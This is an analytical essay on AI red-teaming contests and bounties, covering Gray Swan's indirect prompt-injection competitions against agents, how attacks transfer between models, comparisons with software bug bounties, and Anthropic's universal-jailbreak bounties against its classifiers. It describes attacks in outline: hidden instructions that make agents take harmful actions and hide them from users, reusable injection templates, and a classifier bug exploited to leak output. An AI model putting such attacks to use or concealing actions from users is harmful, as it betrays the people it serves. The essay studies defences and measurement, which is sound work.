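Gray Swan's counts add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, which is 3.46%, or about one in 29. But Zou and colleagues give an average attack success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* printed the 12.7% next to the 62,000 successes, so readers could easily conclude that one attempt in eight had worked.

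The two figures have different denominators. Gray Swan divides successes by chats, while Zou and colleagues define their rate as successes divided by "user sessions". If both figures count the same 62,137 successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 attempts each. Averaging the chat-based rates over models couldn't produce 12.7%, because even the most vulnerable model's rate was 6.49%. Some of the gap may also come from averaging over scenarios, since a scenario with few attempts and a high success rate would then count as much as any other.

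In Gray Swan's next contest, an entrant could try an attack many times and ask for a judgement only when the result looked promising. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of judged submissions, with four attempts per submission. These figures are so close to the 2025 ones that "sessions" may have been something similar, but the match could be a coincidence.

The organisers' other public figures are even less precise. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) cited more than two million attempts, 60,000 violations and one violation in every 25 chats, although the first two numbers imply a rate of at most one in 33. These discrepancies matter little for ranking the models, but only the 3.46% figure is suitable as the success rate in a formula that includes the number of attempts.

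### Replaying the winners

Reusing a known attack takes little effort. Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each pair of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. They ran these on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, and counted the scenarios in which each model broke a rule.

With one query per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, most models failed in close to 100% of scenarios, and within 100 queries nearly all models had failed in most or all of them. The contest itself averaged about 1,860 attempts per model-scenario pair. Böhme and Falk found a similar gap in software between finding known bugs again and finding new ones.

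The replay curve also has a different shape from that of a search for rare flaws. If every scenario had a 40% chance of failing per query, ten queries would break over 99% of them, and even a 20% chance would give 89%. The results look roughly like that, and few scenarios survive hundreds of queries, as one would expect after 1.8 million attempts had already found something that works in each scenario. The range of 10 to 100 queries therefore fairly measures how fast an attacker with a good collection of attacks can break these agents, but it greatly understates the work for somebody starting from nothing.

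### The 2026 contest on hidden instructions

Gray Swan's second contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection and had stricter rules. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if it met the scenario's conditions, which usually required the agent to carry out a harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

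The contest lasted three weeks and had a $40,000 prize pool. It covered 18 scenarios with agents that use tools such as email or shopping sites, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The main results exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which were part of a trial wave. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer. Nine scenarios used only one of these methods.

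| | 2025 contest | Contest published in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 in the main results |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes divided by attempts | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Attempts per scenario on the most robust model | about 2,500 | about 324 |
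| Scenarios in which that model failed | 44 of 44 | 13 of 37 |

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the easiest to attack (4.82%), followed by computer-using agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect that coding agents were harder to attack partly because these transcripts look more like what the models saw in safety training.

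A model's general ability was only weakly related to its robustness. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The developer mattered more. The three Claude models had attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, and the most capable of them had the lowest, while two models from different developers with nearly the same science score had rates of 4.8% and 8.5%. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and those that faced more did not have clearly higher rates, so differences in the number of attackers probably don't explain the ranking.

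### Why the success curves are straight

Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's cumulative successes against the number of attempts made on it. For all 13 models, the curve is close to a straight line. In the blog post *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) described this as "no sign of a plateau" and added that more effort always produced more breaks.

This is correct for successes, but it doesn't show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses at a constant rate. In the forty-flaw example, too, successes add up in a straight line while new flaws take more and more effort to find. The success curve is straight when people keep using methods that work on targets that stay the same.

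The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to an earlier one on the same model and scenario, so changing a single character made it count as new. The 13 models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 pairs, so at least 93% of the 8,648 successes were against a pair that somebody had already broken. Entrants had roughly 1,670 successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 37 scenarios. A curve counting the scenarios in which it was broken must have gone flat at 37, where further effort could not have raised it, but the success curve does not show when that happened.

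The curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B steepen somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that entrants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the sharp rises coincide with the discovery of templates that work in many scenarios. The most successful template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Every successful use of such a template counts toward the success curve, even though the template was discovered only once.

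The share of the total that consists of such reuse is less clear. Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-copies in a sample of 2,679 successful attacks and found five groups that each spanned at least three scenarios, with 117 attacks in all, about 4% of the sample. The true share could be many times higher, because the sample held at most nine attacks per pair, which removes much of the repetition, and the search excluded near-copies confined to one or two scenarios.

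Automated tools provide better evidence that the number of successful attacks can grow without new ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy on 11. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

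The researchers think the programs had mostly reworded a few tricks, and by their measure both collections stopped adding much that was new early on. One of the programs could pass its own check for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. People may vary their attacks more than these programs do because they get bored, but a contest that pays for successes and removes only exact copies also gives them an incentive to reword the same tricks.

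Checking whether discovery slowed down would require plotting the number of distinct methods against the number of attempts, and the result would again depend on what counts as one method. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe the strategies in each submission, grouped the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 broad strategies. The rarest of the 27 appears in 1,152 attempts, about one in 236. If attempts of each kind were spread evenly over the contest, all 27 would very probably have appeared within the first 2,000 attempts. Every strategy had been used more than once by the end, so a Good–Turing estimate would put the chance of a new one at zero, but that only shows that the categories are too broad to measure whether discovery slowed. With the 1,000 clusters, the curve might still have been rising at the end.

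Even a curve of distinct finds might have looked straight for a while, because both contests released scenarios in waves, giving entrants fresh, unbroken targets partway through. Easy finds on the new scenarios could have hidden a slowdown on the old ones. Entrants were also learning, which pushes the curve up even as they run out of easy finds. The published curve combines these effects, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

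### What coverage adds, and what it hides

Coverage ignores repeats, so it is a better guide to how far a search has got. It ranged from 13 of 37 scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 to all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (DeepSeek V3.1 cannot process images and so faced only 29 scenarios, and entrants broke it in all of them.)

No attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. By the rule of three, 324 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9% per attempt, which is higher than the overall rate of 0.5% against the model. At a 0.9% success rate, a persistent attacker would need about 110 attempts on average to succeed.

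Still, the 24 unbroken scenarios can't all have success rates as high as 0.9% per attempt. At that rate, a scenario has a 5% chance of remaining unbroken after 324 attempts, so only about two of 37 would do so by luck. The results also don't fit 37 equally hard scenarios with 324 attempts each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would be broken, but only 13 were. Either the scenarios differed greatly in difficulty or people concentrated on a few of them. Both are probably true, because entrants could choose freely. In that case, some of the 24 received far fewer than 324 attempts, and for a scenario with only 50, the upper bound on the success rate is 6%.

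A large part of the difference between the 13 of 37 and the full coverage of 2025 could come from effort alone, though agents may also have become much harder to break. The most robust model of 2025 faced about 2,500 attempts per scenario, nearly eight times the 324 behind the lower figure. If each attempt in some scenario had a 0.1% chance of success, 324 attempts would break it 28% of the time and 2,500 attempts would break it 92% of the time.

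OpenAI's o3 allows a closer comparison with Opus 4.5. It joined the 2025 contest late and faced only 13,958 attempts, about 317 per scenario, which is almost the same as Opus 4.5 faced. Entrants still broke it in all 44 scenarios. This supports the view that Opus 4.5 was more robust, but entrants already had weeks of tested methods by the time o3 arrived, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. The two contests also had different scenarios and rules for success. The fairest test would be to enter an old model in a new contest, so that old and new models faced the same people and scenarios.

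### Attacks travel from strong models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether an attack found on one model works on others. They reran the 2,679 sampled attacks on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't handle images. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on the model it was found on.

| Attacks that had broken | worked on | in this share of tries |
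| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | each of the other models | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150) | each of the other models | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 (454) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | more vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

In the 2025 contest, attacks on the more robust models also transferred better, and models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Zou says 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model.

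Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit something fundamental in how all these models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. That is plausible, but differences in the scenarios could also explain some of the difference. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 all come from scenarios in which it could be broken, and every model is probably easy to break in those. Attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a much wider range of scenarios, including ones in which nobody broke Opus 4.5. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks within the same scenario, and the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may be too few for that.

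Either way, searching for attacks on an easy target is a poor guide to a hard one. If a developer had tested Opus 4.5 with the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL, the success rate would have been zero, to the nearest percent, even though the crowd broke Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios. The rule of three would put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of similar attacks, but that bound doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody needs on an easy target.

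Someone looking for attacks that work on every model may do better to search on one that is hard to break. A success took about 200 attempts on average on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an attack that worked on Opus 4.5 had a good chance of working on every other model.

Easy targets can still be useful. Across the whole sample, 2.5% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally broken it worked again, so attacks from other models succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time. That is up to three times the 0.5% success rate of entrants' attempts on it during the contest. Entrants could also adapt what worked on one model for another, so some of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 may have started out on weaker models. The transfer experiment can't measure how useful an easy model is for practice, because it reran finished attacks word for word.

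### Reruns, hidden names and missing filters

Many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on the second try was 50% or more, similar to the rate for several of the weak models.

This follows from how the contest selected them, since each attack got only one run per model. An attack that works one time in five will sometimes succeed on that run and be recorded as a find. Four times out of five it is recorded as a failure, although an attacker who sent it ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Coverage can also be wrong in both directions, because one lucky run is enough to count a scenario as broken, and some of the 24 unbroken scenarios may have needed only one more try. Dziemian and colleagues would like to run every attack several times but found it impractical with so many attacks.

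The organizers hid the models' names to spread entrants' attention evenly. Each participant saw a different set of random names, in alphabetical order, with the first one selected by default. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also puts entrants at a disadvantage to real attackers, who usually know which model they are attacking and can look up what has worked on it before.

In other ways the contest was easier than real life. Entrants saw the full conversation up to where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the classifiers and filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. The success rates therefore reflect the models' own training, not the full set of safeguards, and an attack that worked in the contest might fail against the product. Most models also ran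 without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues could test the effect of reasoning only on Kimi K2, where 30% of the sampled attacks worked with it and 35% without.

They call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single-turn attack, because entrants knew so much. This seems too strong, because the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is an average over everybody who tried, including beginners and people testing ideas they expected to fail. A skilled attacker with the same information could do considerably better. They also say, more cautiously, that the rates shouldn't be read as measures of security in real deployments.

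### The government's reading and the relaunched Arena

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own account of the 2026 contest, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which highlights the large differences between models and the one-way transfer of attacks. CAISI helped to design the analysis, so its account isn't an independent check. CAISI's main argument for such contests is that fixed tests go out of date. Attackers adapt their techniques to each target, and a model that resists all known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. The transfer results support this, because old attacks on weak models were nearly worthless as a test of the strongest one.

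CAISI and AISI receive the full data, while each developer gets the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. Gray Swan has released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that didn't work on any closed model. Outsiders can run new attacks in the same scenarios, but they can't do their own count of the 8,648 successful attacks by method.

Gray Swan's relaunched Arena opened in October 2026 with the Indirect Prompt Injection Black contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. He said that models are now much more robust and that attacking them takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing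 to do it. If he is right, a lower success rate in a new contest could come from better models, harder scenarios or a change in who takes part.

Gray Swan has also begun to publish results for individual models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from 19 Arena contests. These tests reuse collected attacks, so they resemble the replays rather than the contests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same chance of success, that would be about 0.15% per attack for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron.

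The gap is far too large for the method alone to explain. The low figure for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret because it depends on where the attacks came from. If most of them first succeeded on weaker models, the transfer results suggest that they would rarely work on a strong one, even if a crowd could find many new weaknesses in it.

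## How much each extra participant adds

Gray Swan's 2026 contest on hidden instructions had 464 participants. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the top 50 accounted for about 88% of the attempts, of the entries submitted for judging, and of the successes.

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts each | about 4,800 | about 79 |
| Entries submitted for judging, each | about 1,190 | about 20 |
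| Successes each | about 150 | about 2.5 |
| Successes divided by attempts | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Measured by attempts, this crowd was equivalent to at most 64 equally active people. (This figure is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of attempts, a standard measure of concentration. It would be lower if the 50 differed much in how many attempts they made.) Effort was nearly as concentrated among Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. The 2025 agent contest averaged about 900 attempts for each of its almost 2,000 participants, but if participation was roughly as uneven, few of them made that many.

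Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the people who made the most attempts succeeded no more often per attempt than everybody else. Dziemian and colleagues may have ranked people separately by attempts and by successes, so the top 50 on each measure may not be quite the same people. Even then, the 50 with the most attempts had at most 88% of the successes, so their success rate was average at best. Persistence alone could therefore explain why a few people had most of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues instead attribute this to a small number of skilled participants. They may still be right, since good attackers might spend most of their attempts on the hardest models, where everyone's success rate is low.

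### Hire the fifty, or recruit the crowd?

If fifty people find nearly all the successful attacks, a developer could hire those fifty and skip the contest. The 2025 results seem to strengthen the case. The top five entrants had probably each broken every model-scenario pair that counted, so any one of them would have produced the same coverage alone, assuming they hadn't learned much from the others.

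But nobody knew beforehand which five it would be. Of the five groups of near-identical attacks from the 2026 contest, the four that worked in the most scenarios each came from a different person, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

If Gray Swan had admitted only 100 of the 464 participants, chosen at random, it would have had a 22% chance of including the participant who wrote the broadest group and a 62% chance of including at least one of the four authors. With a random half of the participants, it would have had only a 6% chance of including all four.

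This probably overstates how much depended on those four people. Each group consists of attacks with very similar wording, which one person reusing a template will naturally produce. Somebody else may have had the same idea but worded it differently, and the search for near-copies would have missed it.

Organisers could test the two arguments by comparing 50 participants picked for their results in an earlier contest with 50 drawn at random. They would repeat the random draw many times, counting how many scenarios each group had broken, and then do the same with groups of 100 and 200. The random draws aren't enough by themselves, because a small random group does badly whether or not anyone could have identified the best people in advance. If the picked group broke nearly as many scenarios as the full crowd, the developer could have hired them. If it did little better than the random groups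 of 50, the crowd was necessary.

Gray Swan may not need a second contest for this. It released the scenarios in waves, so someone could pick the 50 best entrants from the first wave and count how many of the new scenarios they broke in the second. Dziemian and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but CAISI and AISI received the full data and could presumably make it. They would also need to hold the number of attempts equal, or they would only learn that the entrants who tried most often in the first wave also did so in the second.

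### What software bounties show

Companies have paid outsiders to find ordinary software flaws for much longer than for jailbreaks, and we know more about who finds those flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of bounties for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190. Flaws found this way made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. In both programmes the typical recipient had earned only one reward.

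According to a comparison quoted in Network Computing, rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team costs about $500 a day. For roughly the cost of one developer, each company got about a quarter of the flaws it patched. That is a very good deal, although the comparison leaves out the time staff spent reading reports, including those that earned no reward.

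Other bounties have had more prolific finders. *Fixing a Hole*, a study funded by Facebook, covers 61 programmes on the platform HackerOne over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), the 7% of participants with ten or more bugs received 1,622 bounties, and the other 93% received 2,523. The top 1% on HackerOne (six people) averaged 27 bounties each, and the top 1% at Facebook (seven people) averaged 39. People in the top 1% had submitted bugs to an average of nearly five programmes, so their success wasn't limited to one lucky target.

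Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that sells this kind of work, concludes that companies might as well hire these people directly. Its own figures only partly support that. The 93% found 61% of the bugs, and the thirteen people at the very top found about 10%. A company that kept only those thirteen would have lost about nine bugs in ten, unless full-time pay made them far more productive. The top seven at Facebook averaged less than one bug a month and $34,255 a year, so this was probably a sideline for most of them, and they might have found far more if they were paid to do it full-time. Trail of Bits also says that the top group reports the most critical bugs, and a simple count doesn't measure severity.

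The agent contest was much more concentrated than this, with 11% of participants making 88% of successes. 

The difference is probably mostly due to counting, since a bounty pays only once per flaw while the contest also counted repeats. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The first break of each model in each scenario would be the closer equivalent, and these could be distributed quite differently among participants. There were at most 533 of them. The 414 less active people had about 1,040 successes and the top 50 had more, so either group could have made every first break. The top 50's 88% share of successes therefore doesn't show which group found more that was new.

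### Falling returns per person, but not per crowd?

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, argue the opposite of Trail of Bits. They collected data on the rewards paid by 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016, and fitted curves to the number of bugs per programme and per person.

Across programmes, the number of bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs. Within a single programme, however, how often one person found a k-th bug fell as k to the power −1.85, so a tenth bug was about 70 times rarer than a first. Rewards rose for later finds, but not fast enough to make up for their rarity. When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's finds across all programmes, the exponent was −1.05, so a tenth bug was only about 11 times rarer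 than a first.

They conclude that each person has particular skills and habits of mind, finds what those are suited to finding, and then does better to move on. They advise spending money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its 2016 bounty to select people to hire, because this could put off everyone who didn't expect a job offer.

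The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes instead of adding people to one programme. A large company with a lot of software attracts more researchers and also has more bugs to find. In the forty-flaw example, where the target stayed the same size, ten times the effort added only about ten finds. The data also consist of rewards, so they apparently include only researchers who found something. If every researcher counted has at least one bug, it is unsurprising that the total rises roughly in proportion to their number. An organiser can't use this result to estimate how many bugs the next person to register will find, since most people who register may find nothing.

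Individual returns may fall because people run out of ideas or because they leave for newer programmes with easier bugs. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. After the first rush, a programme's rate of finds fell as time to the power −0.4, so the rate dropped to about 40% when the time since launch increased tenfold. Such a decline would occur if bugs became harder to find or if people left.

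A growing community doesn't necessarily bring each company more reports. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (2015) found large, continuously growing communities on HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform. Yet many organisations on HackerOne received fewer reports over time, as Maillart and colleagues recount.

Some evidence suggests that a larger crowd finds more kinds of flaw, not just more flaws. Researchers at Penn State University analysed three and a half years of activity on Wooyun. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, the types of flaw became more varied as the community grew, and the researchers recommended attracting newcomers. Websites and attack techniques also changed over those years, so some of the variety would probably have appeared without the extra people.

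### What happened when Google paid more

The best evidence on what extra participants add comes from a change in Google's rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the bugs Google received before and after the change. The data cover 957 distinct bugs from 487 people in 2023 and 2024, excluding those from special grants and in-person events.

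The number of bugs rose from roughly 37 to 50 a month. Top-tier bugs rose from one every three months to more than three a month, but those rates are based on only about 6 bugs before the change and 20 after it. Two other Google programmes that kept their reward tables the same went from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month, so a general rise in bug hunting probably doesn't explain the increase. Some of it may come from publicity around the separate bounty Google launched for its cloud products in October 2024.

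A small group of highly productive people joined, but the number of newcomers per month did not increase significantly, and the vast majority of newcomers never found a bug. Existing participants found fewer bugs overall than they used to, as usually happens over time, but more of the valuable ones.

This fits neither argument neatly. Google got more finds from about as many new entrants, so counting participants would not have revealed the improvement. But if Google had hired only the best of its existing participants, it would have missed the productive newcomers. Some of them may have had a record with other companies, in which case a well-informed recruiter could have invited them. Wang and colleagues' data contain only reports to Google, so they can't show how many of the newcomers were really unknown.

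### Where models differ from software

A weakness in a model may have many variants, and training the model to resist one wording doesn't necessarily stop the others. A software flaw usually stays fixed once a company fixes it, so the next person has to find something else. In the sample that Dziemian and colleagues searched, the broadest group of attacks in the 2026 contest contained 63 near-copies. The contest counted all 63 as successes, whereas a software bounty might pay for one flaw and close the other 62 reports as duplicates. A developer who wants training data may well want all 63.

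A new model is only partly a new target, because some old attacks still work on it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sampled attacks, these succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 45% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody had adapted any of them to Gemini 3 Pro.

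Maillart and colleagues found that searchers' returns fell steeply when they stayed with one bounty programme and much more slowly when they moved between programmes. AI developers release new models every few months, and if each one is like a newly launched programme, experienced searchers should be worth more for AI than the single-programme results suggest. However, developers receive the attacks on their own models and can train the next model on them, so veterans' favourite methods may be the ones that stop working. Comparing veterans and newcomers on a newly released model, with equal numbers of attempts, would show which effect is larger.

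### The cost of reading the reports

Extra participants also produce extra reports that somebody has to read. Trail of Bits says that only 4–5% of reports to the public bounties of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, or one in every 20 to 25. The average checking time per flaw can also understate the time spent on new participants' reports. Suppose each report takes an hour to check, and 100 reports from regular participants contain five real flaws. A recruitment drive then brings in another 100 reports with one real flaw. The average rises from 20 hours per flaw to 33, but the extra flaw took 100 hours to find.

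AI tools have made reports much easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, struggled with a large number of worthless AI-written reports during 2025. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he first made people declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He tried bans, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

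In March the project returned to HackerOne, and Stenberg found that the junk reports had gone and that the reports coming in were better and more numerous. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he thinks the main reason is better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same change. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, he says more than twenty open-source projects confirmed the trend in a poll he calls totally unscientific.

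Good reports became a burden too. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), said that by late May they were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. Most were long and detailed. Stenberg was working more than ever and still couldn't keep up, and few of the people who reported problems helped to fix them. For a project in this position, another capable participant adds to the list of known flaws but doesn't necessarily make the software safer right away.

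It is also unclear how many independent searchers such a crowd is equivalent to. If a thousand people run the same AI tool on the same code, their results will be highly correlated, and by the formula for correlated searchers they may be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones.

The 2026 agent contest received 67,634 submissions in three weeks, about 3,200 a day. The organisers could judge them automatically because they had fixed the goals beforehand. Curl's volunteers, by contrast, have to work out whether each reported flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone has already reported it. With automated judging, extra participants add little work, but it only detects failures the organisers thought to include, so an entrant who got an agent to do something harmful that wasn't on the list would have scored nothing.

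## Bounties for a universal jailbreak

A bounty for a universal jailbreak is a search for a single success, whereas the agent contests counted thousands. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why Anthropic cares so much about this kind of jailbreak. They have in mind somebody without scientific training who wants help with a weapon, can't check whether an answer is right, and needs specifics rather than general knowledge for many separate steps. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, so he would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A real attacker would retry the steps that failed, which would improve his odds, but with a universal jailbreak he wouldn't need to.

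### Anthropic's searches in order

In 2024 Anthropic added two prototype classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one to check users' messages and one to check the model's replies. About 800 people applied to attack the system. Anthropic used an older Claude model to score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

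They filed 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues analysed 85. No report had acceptable answers to all ten questions, although an acceptable answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens (perhaps a hundred words) after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair for comparing classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

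Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two.

One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another's jailbreak a borderline case because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer himself and rework the method for some other questions. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic had promised $10,000 for the first full pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, but it gave all four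 a prize and paid $55,000 in total.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited participants up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that bounty ended, the participants moved to an ongoing one on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably includes the results. It reports on searches against four successive systems, the first protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the next two protecting Opus 4. The paper calls an attack "high-risk" if it got at least six of eight questions answered with half the detail of an unguarded model.

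| System | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks found on the last-generation system worked on all eight questions, as did one of the two found on the exchange classifier. The finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the first four and 100 hours on the fifth. All five were universal jailbreaks by the standard Anthropic had used for its prototype, but the best-publicised results (none in 2024, one in the demo, none in 2026) don't include them.

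The 2026 headline is about the production system. In about 1,736 hours, participants made one high-risk find, which took 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes this as the lowest rate of successful attacks on any approach it has tested. The rate is the lowest in the table, but the counts are tiny. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

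Pooling the newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence that they are better than the last generation. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts. If they were no harder to break than the last generation, a gap this large in their favour would appear by chance only 4% or 5% of the time. But this calculation treats each find as independent, and one person with one good idea may have filed several reports.

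### What the hours rule out

The rule of three works for hours as well as attempts if finds occur at a constant rate. The last column below shows the highest rate consistent with each search's results at the 95% confidence level. For a search with one find, 4.7 replaces 3 in the calculation.

| Search | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype, 2024 | 3,000 | 0 | one per 1,000 hours |
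| Public demo, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Production system, 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | one per 580 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | one per 330 hours |

If people could find universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one in the demo's 3,700 hours. The prototype's clean record therefore gave no good reason to expect the demo to end without one. Even without the rule, if the two systems were equally hard to break and people found exactly one universal jailbreak in the two events' combined 6,700 hours, there would be a 55% chance that they found it in the demo.

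The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' mean estimate for the prototype is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The bound tightens to one find per 1,570 hours using the mean, and to one per 2,470 hours using the top of the interval.

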